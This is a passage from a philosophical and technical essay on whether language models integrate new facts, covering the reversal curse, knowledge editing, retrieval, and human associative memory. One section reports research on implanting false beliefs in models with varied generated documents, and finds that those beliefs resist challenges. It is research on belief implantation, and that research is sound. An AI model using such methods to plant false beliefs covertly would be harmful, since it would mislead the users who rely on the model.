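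*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, treats reversal as one case of a wider problem. The title comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food in it. When they were hungry later, they ran to where the food was, so they had learned its location before it was of any use to them.

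Suppose a model trains on a text x ("Plato taught Aristotle"), a question t about it ("Who did Plato teach?") and the answer f(x, t) ("Aristotle"). Let t′ be another question, "Who taught Aristotle?" According to the paper, the model does not generally store the answer f(x, t′) as a result of this training, even if it could work out that answer whenever x was in its prompt.

One experiment shows that a model can fail to use knowledge it can recite, even when the test doesn't reverse the order of the terms. The training data contained definitions of 4,096 codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols, along with messages encoded in them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition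 in the prompt, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols. Both the definition and the test run from input to output, so the order of the terms can't explain this failure.

Lampinen and colleagues propose that models need something like *episodic memory*, the memory of particular experiences, which in humans and rats depends on the hippocampus. Retrieving the original text into the prompt lets a model read the information instead of recalling it. When they gave the model the relevant training document along with some irrelevant ones, its scores on held-out reversals and codebook symbols rose from near zero to a high level. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval also helped agents find objects they had passed but never had to look for, though they still did much worse than with familiar targets.

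Retrieval supplies the premise, but the model must already have learned to use it. In the reversal experiment, one training document in eight contained a fact and its reverse together. When the team removed these documents, the model with retrieval answered only about 12% of the held-out reversals. A similar change reduced the codebook score to about 6%.

The experimenters also chose the right document for the model, so they didn't test the hard problem of finding it. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason in steps from edited facts. A separate program searches for the stored fact most similar to each question and adds it to the prompt. This should work well if the question names the subject of the edit, but it may work less well if the question doesn't, like the one about the founder of Paisley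 Park Records.

### When supplied facts fail to help

A model may not use the right facts even when they are in the prompt. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 multi-step problems about Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. They split each problem into the facts it requires and ask the model about each fact ten times. If the model's most frequent answer is wrong, they count the fact as missing. They then compare the model's performance on the whole problem with and without the missing facts in the prompt.

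A model passes only if its final answer is right and its written reasoning contains every required fact. These are the pass rates:

| Model | Wikipedia: without facts | Wikipedia: with facts | Programming: without | Programming: with | Mathematics: without | Mathematics: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 (1.7B) | 4.5% | 83.6% | 17.4% | 18.3% | 48.3% | 49.2% |
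| Qwen-3 (8B) | 10.3% | 77.7% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 35.9% | 36.8% | 79.3% | 86.4% |

On Wikipedia questions, the facts made a large difference to the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini but almost none to Llama. Size can't be the reason, because the Llama model is several times larger than the smaller Qwen. Fine-tuning on the missing facts hardly helped any model. For example, the smaller Qwen's score on Wikipedia questions rose only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

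Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make a model perform worse, but the clearer harm came from irrelevant facts. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 Wikipedia questions, the smaller Qwen's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. When they added only the facts a question needed, without asking for longer reasoning, the declines were all within the margin of error.

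The small gains in programming and mathematics are weaker evidence of poor integration than they appear. Models already knew more of the required facts in these areas, so the prompt added less new information. A program can also fail for reasons unrelated to the supplied facts. OpenAI's o4-mini included every required fact in 77.0% of the programming problems but passed only 40.6%.

The paper describes these failures as conflicts between new facts and what the model has already learned. That fits some cases, such as a model that still names an earlier prime minister as the current one. But a model that gives ten different wrong answers to the same question may not have learned any answer that the new fact could contradict.

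### Many documents about one fact

Among methods that change the weights, Slocum and colleagues' training on generated documents spread a new fact much further than AlphaEdit did. They used documents such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages to implant 24 false facts, some plausible and some absurd.

Besides the bakery's maintenance budget, the indirect tests included requests that did not mention the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, such as writing code for a smart oven and safety rules for a commercial kitchen. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

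The variety of the documents mattered more than their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them, down to a set in which every document paraphrased the same description. More variety made little difference on direct questions but led to much better results on the indirect ones. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar for simple recall. Their models memorised biographies in a single wording almost perfectly after up to 1,350 exposures. But Allen-Zhu and Li could train models to answer questions about people outside the question set only when the biographies came in varied wordings.

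Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with what it has already learned. A simpler possibility is that varied documents state more of the consequences. The description used to generate them includes possible implications of the false fact, and a collection of 40,000 texts about hot ovens may well contain some about kitchen safety. The estimate about distant planets looks more like a real inference, because it is so far from the original claim. We could settle the question by removing every document that mentions a particular consequence before training, then testing the model on that consequence.

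These beliefs also survived criticism better than beliefs from a prompt. When the experimenters told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, the documents' effect weakened only slightly. A model that had the false fact in its prompt often gave it up. Sutradhar and Roger made beliefs from a prompt more durable by training a model to accept facts from its prompt, but the model still gave up those beliefs under repeated challenges more easily than beliefs from documents.

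A new belief can be durable without being integrated. In an integrated system, the new belief affects other beliefs, and contrary knowledge counts against it. Slocum and colleagues found that new beliefs influenced other beliefs more than contrary knowledge weakened the new ones. In one case, a Qwen model reasoning about cakes noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Existing knowledge did have some influence, since new beliefs that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge. The model may also have had fair reason to keep its belief about cakes, because it had read thousands of documents that supported it.

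New information can also spread too far. In early versions of the method, models mentioned the implanted fact in answers to questions only distantly related to it. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the generated documents with a special prefix reduced this considerably.

### Practice at using a new fact

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, train models to use a new fact as well as state it. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's. Their method has three steps:

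1. Another model writes a background story that explains the change.
2. The model to be updated writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as what the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling is.
3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. The model being updated, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

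In the third step, training reduces the difference between two probability distributions over the response r:

KL( p_teacher(r given c, q) ‖ p_student(r given q) )

Here q is the question and c is the story. The teacher draws the conclusion from the premise in its context, and the student learns to produce the same conclusion from its weights.

A control version used the same teacher and student but asked only direct questions about the new fact, such as who runs McDonald's. The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores on multi-step questions, which the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The realistic updates are changes such as a new official or company head, with an invented person in the post. The counterfactual updates come from MQuAKE.

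| Method | Realistic updates | Realistic, two or three new facts | Counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct questions | 86.5% | 36.5% | 23.7% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 88.7% | 62.5% | 36.0% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 93.8% | 71.9% | 89.0% |

Practice with multi-step questions raised the score on counterfactual updates from 36.0% to 89.0%. All the methods except AlphaEdit taught the model to answer direct questions about these updates almost perfectly, so the gain did not come from better recall.

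The results for realistic updates are more surprising, because ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions already reached 86.5%. This seems to contradict Shi, whose fine-tuned models scored 30% when they had to take a further step from the edited fact. The position of the new fact probably explains the difference. A model has little information about an invented person, so many of these questions probably end with that person's name rather than requiring a further step from it. Shi's fine-tuned models also did well when the answer was the new word itself.

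It is hard to say how much of the gain on counterfactual updates comes from inference, because some of the practice questions may have used the same intermediate facts as the test. The model did nearly as well on questions in unfamiliar wordings, which rules out memorised phrasing but not memorised consequences. Shi had also tried practice questions, with almost no benefit, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the stories with bare statements of the new facts lowered the scores, partly because the teacher then treated the facts as assumptions it had to accept for the sake of the question.

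Writing out the reasoning usually helps with two-hop questions, but it could undo the training. When the student had been trained to give only final answers, its score on counterfactual updates fell from 89.0% to 43.6% once it wrote out its reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, but labelled it fictional and reverted to what the student had learned before. The score was 83.0% if the student had also been trained to imitate the teacher's reasoning. So a model can use a new fact in quick answers and still favour older knowledge when its written reasoning includes both.

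### Facts that no training document states

In all these cases, the training text contains the new fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left it out. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance between known cities and an unknown one called "City 50337". One example puts it 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance places the city on a circle, a second usually leaves two points, and a third is normally enough to choose between them. No document included the fact that the city was Paris. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not guess the city from a near neighbour.

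When asked to name the unknown cities, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The models answered without written reasoning, and their training data contained only distances and directions.

In another task, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names, such as one that adds 14. They could often write down a function's definition. They could also work backwards from an output to an input, although they had always seen the input first. Treutlein and colleagues say the reversal curse did not prevent this because the functions follow a rule, unlike the arbitrary link between a name and a film, and because the models already knew how to invert such rules. A model that has identified the function as "add 14" can subtract 14 without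 having stored each pair in reverse.

The models were much worse at composing two functions they had learned, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points even though they had been trained to compose other functions from the same set.

GPT-3.5 did better on every task after fine-tuning than when it was given up to 200 training examples in the prompt and not allowed to write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning had the advantage of using thousands of examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt barely helped. Gradient descent seems well suited to finding one hidden value that explains many observations. If the easiest way to predict all the distances is to represent City 50337 much like Paris, then the model's information about Paris, including its food, becomes available for City 50337 too.

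### Facts that support new learning

More recent work suggests that whether new knowledge reaches its consequences depends on how the model stores the older knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish *active* facts, which help a model learn something new, from *inert* facts, which it can only recall. They invented relations that depend on real ones. For example, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal, with a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They taught models that Paris has the crab, without mentioning continents, and then asked which animal Munich has.

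Before this training, they measured how easily a simple classifier could read the continent from the model's vector for a city. The classifier reduces the vector to 16 numbers, z, and computes

softmax(Wz + b)

The classifier computes one weighted sum per continent and turns the sums into probabilities. Across 70 relations, its accuracy predicted how well the new relation would extend to cities outside the training set. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after controls for the size of the relation, how often its subjects appear in text, and how well the model could recall the original facts.

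The training never included Munich's animal, so the models did not just repeat a consequence they had read. But they may not have used "Munich is in Europe" as a premise either. If they had, a wrong animal should usually match the model's own mistake about the continent. Instead, the wrong animals matched the classifier's guesses more often than the model's own answers about the continent. This suggests that the model gave Munich the crab because Munich's vector resembles the vector for Paris, whatever the model would have said about Munich's continent. Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalization and distinguish it from entailment, in which the new fact has to follow from the old ones.

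### When the inference takes place

Most of the successful methods rely on a model's ability to draw conclusions from text it can read. When the fact is in the prompt, the model draws them while answering. When a method trains on generated conclusions or a teacher's answers, the conclusions are drawn before training and then stored as separate items. These stored conclusions may not change when the premise does, just as someone who has forgotten why they believe Ann is Carla's grandmother may go on believing it after the reason turns out to be false. We could test this by replacing Robert Sterling with another head of McDonald's, training only on direct questions about the change, and checking whether the model's answers to the old practice questions change too. Gao and colleagues list conflicting updates as an unsolved problem for their method.

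Inference from the weights alone is less common, but it does happen. Examples include City 50337, Balesni and colleagues' fictional people, and Shi's LEGIBLE edits. In each case, training connected something new to something the model already knew well. Balesni and colleagues' models could not chain two new facts without written reasoning. The main exception is Gao and colleagues' student model, which scored 62.5% on questions about several new facts after training only on direct questions. The background stories, which the student still saw in about a tenth of its training, may have contributed to this result.

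## Do the failures show that learned roles are fragmentary?

Some new facts reach their consequences, but many don't, which suggests the following argument:

1. If the words in a system have integrated roles, a change in what the system holds about something spreads to the immediate consequences of that change.
2. In language models, new and edited facts often fail to spread to their immediate consequences.
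3. So the words in language models have fragmentary roles, whose parts can be present or change without each other.

Premise 1 is false if it covers every immediate consequence, because people miss some of those too. If a single miss were enough to make a role fragmentary, the words people use would also have fragmentary roles, and the argument would not distinguish models from people. We can repair the premise by making fragmentation a matter of degree, so that roles are more fragmentary the more often a change fails to reach its immediate consequences.

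A harder problem is that premise 1 confuses a word's role with the facts we use the word to state. A calculator with a broken 7 key can't answer 7 × 8, but it still correctly multiplies any numbers that can be entered. Likewise, a model could be able to infer "child" from "mother" but fail to apply the inference to Mary Lee Pfeiffer, because the fact about her isn't available when the question starts with her name. So premise 1 should require that the new information be available to the inferences in question. With that condition added, a failure may be due to poor availability rather than to the role.

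Premise 2 holds for facts that next-token models learn in one order, since their accuracy in the reverse order is usually near zero. It also holds for targeted edits, after which Llama 3 drew only about a fifth of the logical consequences, though the editing method causes part of that failure. It mostly doesn't hold for facts in the prompt. Edits can also change a model's other answers. Most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted were new answers rather than the ones the model gave before the edit.

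### Retrieval and inference

The failures may be due to memory. Someone who can't recall a fact can't reason from it, but we wouldn't conclude that they misunderstand the words in it. The account of the mind in Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) makes this objection precise.

Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most of us have to think about it, although we already knew that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. If someone had told us beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", we might have thought we already knew that. Elga and Rayo say that we had the information all along, but it was not accessible (immediately available) for answering that question. The Tom Cruise case has the same structure.

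| | Word puzzle | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Easy question | Does "dreamt" end in "mt"? | Who is Tom Cruise's mother? |
| Hard question | Which English word ends in "mt"? | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? |
| Possible way round | Run through words and check how each one ends | List celebrities and check who each one's mother is |

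In an even closer example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives there. If we say he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an *access table*, which lists the information available to it under each condition, such as being given a name and asked for an apartment. GPT-4's table would have different entries for questions that start from the child and questions that start from the parent.

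An access table explains something only if its conditions are fairly general. If every question needs its own row, the table is just a list of test results. Elga and Rayo accept this requirement, which reversal failures meet more easily than edit failures do. One condition, whether the question starts with the term that came first in training, accounts for a great many reversal results. Edit results are harder to summarize because success also depends on the layer, the wording and which other facts share the same weights.

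The model differs from the human examples in two ways. First, solving the puzzle changes the solver, who will probably think of "dreamt" at once next time, while a model that works out the answer in one conversation has the same weights in the next. Second, Jack has a sense of knowing the name. Berglund and colleagues found nothing comparable in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one, so there may have been nothing to retrieve in that direction.

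The best reply to the retrieval objection is that some accounts count retrieval as part of inferential role. Block's account, for example, includes which premises a thinker looks for when given a question. If a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son never leads the model to retrieve the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, part of what Block counts as the role is missing. The fact is also not integrated, in the sense of being available for use as a premise, whether or not retrieval is part of its role.

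Some failures also occur when the model doesn't need to retrieve anything. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a bad chess player who considers both the rules and the position of the pieces and still chooses the worse move. He didn't lack access to either, since he took both into account. Most of the models that had to work out a birth year from statements in their prompt, without writing out the steps, were in a similar situation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from limits on access to information that come from how a thinker processes representations. Two-hop questions seem to involve both. A model that finds the bridge entity too late has the second fact but too few layers left to look it up.

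In people, it is hard to tell a bad search from badly organised information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, treat the two as equivalent for their purposes and write that they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell which is at work. The distinction is a bit easier to test in models. When Shi inserted the right representation at the bridge, the edited models recovered most of their accuracy, so the second fact was in place but the models lacked a usable way of getting to it.

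### New names and familiar words

Most of the tests use invented people, or people about whom little has been written, such as celebrities' parents. A model that can't reverse a fact about the invented composer Uriah Hawthorne has a gap in what it can do with his name. That may not be evidence of a gap in what it has learned about the word "composer", which appears in a great many of the sentences it was trained on.

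One reply is that understanding "composer" or "mother" includes being able to use the word with a name one has just learned. A child who could apply "mother" only to familiar families would not have mastered the word. But models can often apply a role word to a new name when the new fact is in the prompt. Zhu and Liu's small models could also do this when the fact was stored only in their weights. They inferred "son" from "father" for new pairs of names, as long as the question kept the names in their original order.

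A shortage of text about a subject can't explain all the failures. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J, the edits carried over to far fewer of their logical consequences for popular subjects than for randomly chosen ones.

The objection succeeds for relation words but not for names. A name's role depends almost entirely on particular facts about its bearer. If a model can give "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as an answer but can't answer a question that starts from that name, it lacks half of what a speaker normally does with a name. The word "mother" can lose its connection to this one family and keep nearly all of its role.

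### Two kinds of holism

The numbered argument doesn't mention meaning, and it doesn't imply that meaning holism is false of language models. Holism concerns which links fix a word's meaning, not whether a change in one link spreads to the others.

There is, however, a related view that the failures do count against. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call it the Web, after the familiar metaphor of a web of belief, and break it down into five theses:

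- All beliefs are in a single database.
- Revising a belief depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs.
- When one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it.
- The mind does not keep duplicates of a belief.
- The more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is.

None of the five theses is about what words mean, so the Web and meaning holism can each be true without the other. But if we treat what a model holds as its beliefs, the third thesis is false of edited models. ROME's edits don't make the other facts adjust, which is why ChainEdit has to write in the consequences separately. The models in these tests were therefore not webs of belief in which changing one fact changes the rest.

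Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the Web does not describe people either, so it is important to know how well people do on similar tests.

### Forward and backward recall in people

Psychologists have long argued over whether someone who learns a pair of words forms one association or two. On the *associative symmetry hypothesis*, the two words become a single unit that either word can bring back. On the *independent association hypothesis*, the link from the first word to the second is separate from the link in the other direction, and each can change without the other. Whether a repaired model has one shared entry or two is much the same question.

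The mathematics is also familiar. Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), writes one model of a learned pair as

γ_f b aᵀ + γ_b a bᵀ

The small matrix that stored "A is B" has a strength for each direction, γ_f from A to B and γ_b from B to A. The two strengths are always equal under the symmetry hypothesis and vary separately under the independence hypothesis. Next-token training on "A is B" raises γ_f and leaves γ_b at zero.

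In Kahana's experiment, people studied random pairs of words and recalled the second word from the first 56.9% of the time and the first from the second 56.5% of the time. Two separate links could happen to be equally strong on average, so Kahana tested each pair twice. If the links were independent, success in one direction should do little to predict success in the other. But the two results were about as strongly correlated when the direction changed between tests (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) as when it stayed the same (0.88). Aenugu and Huber warn that such correlations can make memory look more symmetrical than it is, since a person with a good memory tends to do well on both tests.

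Pairs of related words give a different result. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had people learn 30 unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", and 30 related ones, such as "teacher" and "classroom". They then tested each pair repeatedly, switching direction each time. With unrelated pairs, people improved from each test to the next, even though the direction had changed. With related pairs, practice in one direction improved later tests only in that direction. Popov and colleagues conclude that people store related pairs as two links, one for each direction.

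So human memory may also store a pair as two links, one in each direction, including for pairs that are more like ordinary facts than "baker" and "mountain" is. Strengthening one link leaves the other unchanged, somewhat as editing a model's knowledge does. But people who study a pair in one order usually learn both links, whereas a next-token model learns only one.

People may learn the second, backward link partly by rehearsing. Someone who reads "absence, hollow" can silently repeat the words in either order, which would amount to training in both directions. Kahana mentions a 1970 experiment in which Wollen, Fox and Lowry made rehearsal difficult by showing pairs quickly and having people read them aloud. Partway through learning, people tested forwards remembered more than people tested backwards. If rehearsal explains much of human symmetry, the fairest comparison is with a model that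 writes out reversals of its training text and then trains on them. Such models do much better.

People's recall is less symmetrical for longer sequences. After recalling a word from a list, they are about twice as likely to go on to the next word as to the one before, and most of us are slow at reciting the alphabet backwards. GPT-4 has trouble recalling the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, but a person who had memorised the novel would probably have trouble too. However, Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models, which show no learning in the reverse direction.

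### Reversible symbols in people and other animals

Tests with word pairs rely on words that people already know and can say to themselves. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) used new pairings of pictures and meaningless speech sounds, and measured brain activity so that nobody had to report anything. Over three days, 31 people saw and heard four pairs, each always in the same order. In the scanner, they sometimes got a wrong pair, either in the usual order or in reverse. A stronger response to wrong pairs than to right ones would indicate surprise.

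People's brains responded more strongly to wrong pairs in both orders, and no region showed a significant difference between the orders. Two macaques needed about 960 presentations of each pair before they showed this effect, and then only in the order they had learned. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the speech sounds with shapes and made some pairs signal a larger reward. Three macaques learned much faster but still showed no surprise at wrong pairs in the reverse order.

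Researchers looked beneath the overt answers of both language models and macaques for a trace of the reverse link and found none. But the animal evidence is too thin to justify grouping the two together. In its assessment of *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, the journal described the human evidence as solid and the macaque evidence as incomplete, because the two species differ in their experience and in how they learn. There are also reports of a sea lion and a beluga whale that reversed what they had learned.

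It also isn't clear that people reverse associations by inference. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people which of two images to choose after seeing a third. They designed some of the pairings so that reversing them gave the wrong answer. For instance, picture 5 went with pattern 5, but pattern 5 went with picture 8. People did worse when the wrong choice was the reversed pairing, even with a one-second gap between the first image and the choices. They seem to have reversed the pairings automatically, even though doing so led to mistakes.

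This weakens the case against models. If people reverse "A goes with B" because their memory tends to make links symmetrical, whether or not the reverse is true, then a model without that tendency lacks a feature of human memory but doesn't necessarily have a worse grasp of "mother". A symmetrical link wouldn't be enough to understand relations such as kinship anyway, since one also has to know that the inverse of "mother" is "child" and that the inverse of "likes" isn't "likes". But the pictures and patterns were new to the participants and hard to name. If people can reverse links they have just learned between unfamiliar things, unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain away a model's failure to do so.

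The identity bridge, the repair that adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", has a parallel in research on pigeons. Navarro and Wasserman describe an experiment in which pigeons were more likely to reverse a pairing if they had also learned to match each picture to itself, though not every later study found this. Urcuioli suggests that a pigeon may treat a picture as two different things, depending on whether it comes first or appears as a choice, and that matching it to itself joins the two. Wang and Sun similarly argue that transformers represent Bob differently as the subject of a question and as its answer.

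### Fragmented belief

Failing to recall a name in the reverse direction is a small lapse. Philosophers who write about fragmented belief have in mind a more serious one, in which a person holds conflicting beliefs without noticing. In *Logic for equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions and never put all three together. Christopher Cherniak, whose 1986 work is cited in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, sometimes described such fragments as mental files.

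Bendaña and Mandelbaum turn this into a theory that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments and that context determines which fragment is active. A person normally updates one fragment at a time, and several fragments can hold copies of the same belief. They point to experiments in which a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then learns in a second room that it doesn't. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The same thing happens with people. If the second lesson changed only the copy that was active at the time, the original copy would still be there.

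Some results with models fit this account. For example, Slocum and colleagues' model used the inverse cube law in one context and rejected it in another. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also expect the beliefs with the most copies to be the hardest to change. This could be one reason edits to facts about popular subjects propagate so poorly, since the training text presumably states facts about those subjects in more ways and more places.

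The theory also fits language models less well in how it treats contradictions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that a contradiction within a single fragment sets off a process that removes it. Once Lewis put his beliefs together, he revised them, concluding that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. A model might make the same correction if its prompt contained all three of his original beliefs, but its weights would not change, so it would start the next conversation with the old beliefs.

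The other mismatch is that fragments are supposed to be isolated from each other and internally consistent. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, a companion paper by Elga and Rayo, likewise assumes that a divided mind is locally coherent. But the edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria also affected the negation of that statement, because the two share a great deal in the weights. Edits also change the nationality of people not named in them. In these cases, the information is too closely connected to the wrong things. "Fragmented" describes an edit whose consequences the model doesn't infer, but it is a poor description of one that affects other statements because they are similar.

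### From directional storage to fragmentary roles

The numbered argument moves straight from failed tests to fragmentary roles. Three separate conclusions are available, and each says more about a model's words than the one before:

1. Storage is directional. What training on "A is B" puts in the weights leads from A to B, not from B to A.
2. Access is fragmented. The model has a piece of information that it can use for some questions but not for others to which it is equally relevant.
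3. The role is fragmentary. The inferences that make up a word's role are themselves present in some uses of the word and missing from others.

Behaviour alone can't establish directional storage. Elga and Rayo point out that access tables don't specify the mechanism that produces them, and a single store with a one-way search could give the same answers. The case for directional storage therefore depends on influence functions, analysis of training, and experiments that change what the model has to predict. The table shows how much several of the main findings establish.

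| Finding | Furthest conclusion it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that put the name first have little influence on predicting the name from a description | Storage is directional | The method covers only small changes to a trained model |
| Training that never hides A leaves reverse accuracy at 0% | Storage is directional | It shows what a model must practise, not how it stores the result |
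| Models can pick the right name from four options but can't produce it unaided | Access is fragmented | It holds only for facts that put the name first |
| An edited model can take the next step once it has the right representation of the new country | Access is fragmented | The editing method caused part of the problem |
| A model can recite a codebook but can't encode messages with parts of it | The role is fragmentary | The symbols are artificial |
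| The probability a model gives to an answer differs from the probability it gives to "true" for the same statement | The role is fragmentary | The clearest result comes from a very small model |

Whether fragmented access shows that a role is fragmentary depends on what information the model can't access. A model that can't retrieve a fact about one family can still have the whole rule that connects "mother" with "child". But when the inaccessible information is the rule itself, fragmented access is the same thing as a fragmentary role. The codebook experiment is therefore stronger evidence of fragmentary roles than the celebrity test, because a codebook is just a rule for using symbols, and the model could state parts of the rule that it couldn't follow.

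The result about "true" matters more, because "true" is an ordinary word with a very simple rule. Anyone who accepts that Grace went to San Salvador University should accept that it is true that she did. Hase and colleagues' small model broke this rule even before any editing. Liu and colleagues' larger model broke it after editing, though the editing method may be part of the cause. The reversal experiments have no comparable result for "mother", and Zhu and Liu's models are evidence against fragmentation.

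For names, the case for the third conclusion is fairly strong, at least in next-token models trained on a name on only one side of a fact. For relation words, the tests mostly vary the facts and keep the rule fixed. A more direct test would change the rule. For example, we could teach a model an invented kinship word, "tavin", for a mother's sister, along with the family trees of several hundred people, and then train it on documents saying that "tavin" now means a father's sister. If the model changed its answers only for the families in those documents, the role of "tavin" would be fragmentary, even if the model could recite the new definition.

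## What the results mean for theories that tie meaning to inferential role

Whether a fragmentary role matters to meaning depends on which theory of meaning is right. Most role theories are older than language models, and nobody designed them with the reversal curse in mind, so we have to work out what they imply about these failures from what their authors wrote about other cases. The exception is Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who discuss edited models directly in *Are Language Models Rational?*

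### Relations among internal states

Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to each other. They consider it an empirical question whether training on text produces the right relations, and they think the evidence so far shows that it partly does. Much of their evidence concerns the geometry of a model's vectors. For example, models trained only on text recover much of the structure of colour space, and researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a list of matching words.

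Distances between vectors can't reveal a one-way link, because the distance is the same in both directions. A model could place "Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" where we would expect and still be unable to get from Pfeiffer to Cruise. But the relations Piantadosi and Hill describe include more than distances. They write that a symbol means AND only if it combines with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Reversal and editing experiments test relations of this kind, because they show which states lead to which others.

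Piantadosi and Hill treat meaning as a matter of degree. The word "water" had a meaning before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched its role by connecting it with "hydrogen" and "oxygen". By the same reasoning, if a model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, her name still has meaning for the model, but its role is thin. This seems reasonable for names. But it also means hardly any failure could count against the claim that a model's words have meaning, so the claim is not very informative until someone specifies how much of a role a word needs to be meaningful.

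Piantadosi and Hill's standard for AND is stricter, which creates a problem for them if it extends to other logical words. The edit to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship also spread to its negation, and Hase and colleagues' small model used "true" inconsistently even before editing. By that standard, a symbol that combined with TRUE and FALSE this unreliably would not mean AND, so Piantadosi and Hill should worry more about failures with "not" and "true" than about failures with names.

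### One role or two

The evidence on masking suggests that a repaired model stores "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. If so, the model still has one role under Block's definition, though that role has two causes. Block defines a role as a pair of sets of inferences, so it doesn't depend on how the system stores those inferences.

Piantadosi and Hill similarly describe how networks might learn logic through *Church encoding*, a technique from mathematical logic in which one system builds representations that interact with each other as another system's symbols do. A network's states have the roles of "and", "true" and "false" if they interact as those symbols should, however the weights produce the interaction.

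The answer is less clear once we consider how models respond to new information. Block's roles include the effects that a thought would have had if stimuli had been different. Suppose two models answer every question about Alice and Bob alike, but one draws on a single shared entry and the other on two separate entries. If we then train both on the news that Alice has left Bob for Carl, the model with the shared entry might stop naming Alice as Bob's wife while the other continues to do so.

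This is a difference in role only if further training counts as a stimulus and not as a change to the thinker. Hearing the news about Alice is plainly a stimulus for a person, and the closest equivalent for a model is text in its prompt. A ROME edit is more like surgery, and what would happen after surgery seems a poor guide to what a word means now. Ordinary fine-tuning falls in between. A theorist who counts fine-tuning as a way of receiving news should say that the two models have different roles, even though we could not tell them apart today by questioning them.

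### Which dispositions count

*Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription* (Whiting 2008) describes inferential role theories as explaining a word's meaning either by the inferences people are disposed to make with it or by the inferences they treat as proper. The dispositional version has to account for a model whose dispositions depend on whether the premise is in the prompt or was learned in training. GPT-3 reversed almost every fact in its prompt but almost none of the facts it had learned in fine-tuning. Both dispositions are real, just as a glass can be disposed to break on stone but not on carpet.

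Suppose that a model's inferences from facts in its prompt count towards a word's inferential role. Relation words then do fairly well. GPT-3 could infer who the composer was from a sentence stating that Uriah Hawthorne was the composer, so it had at least that much of the role of "composer". But invented names would have hardly any role of their own. If the prompt supplies everything that a model can infer about Hawthorne, the name's role belongs to the text as much as to the model.

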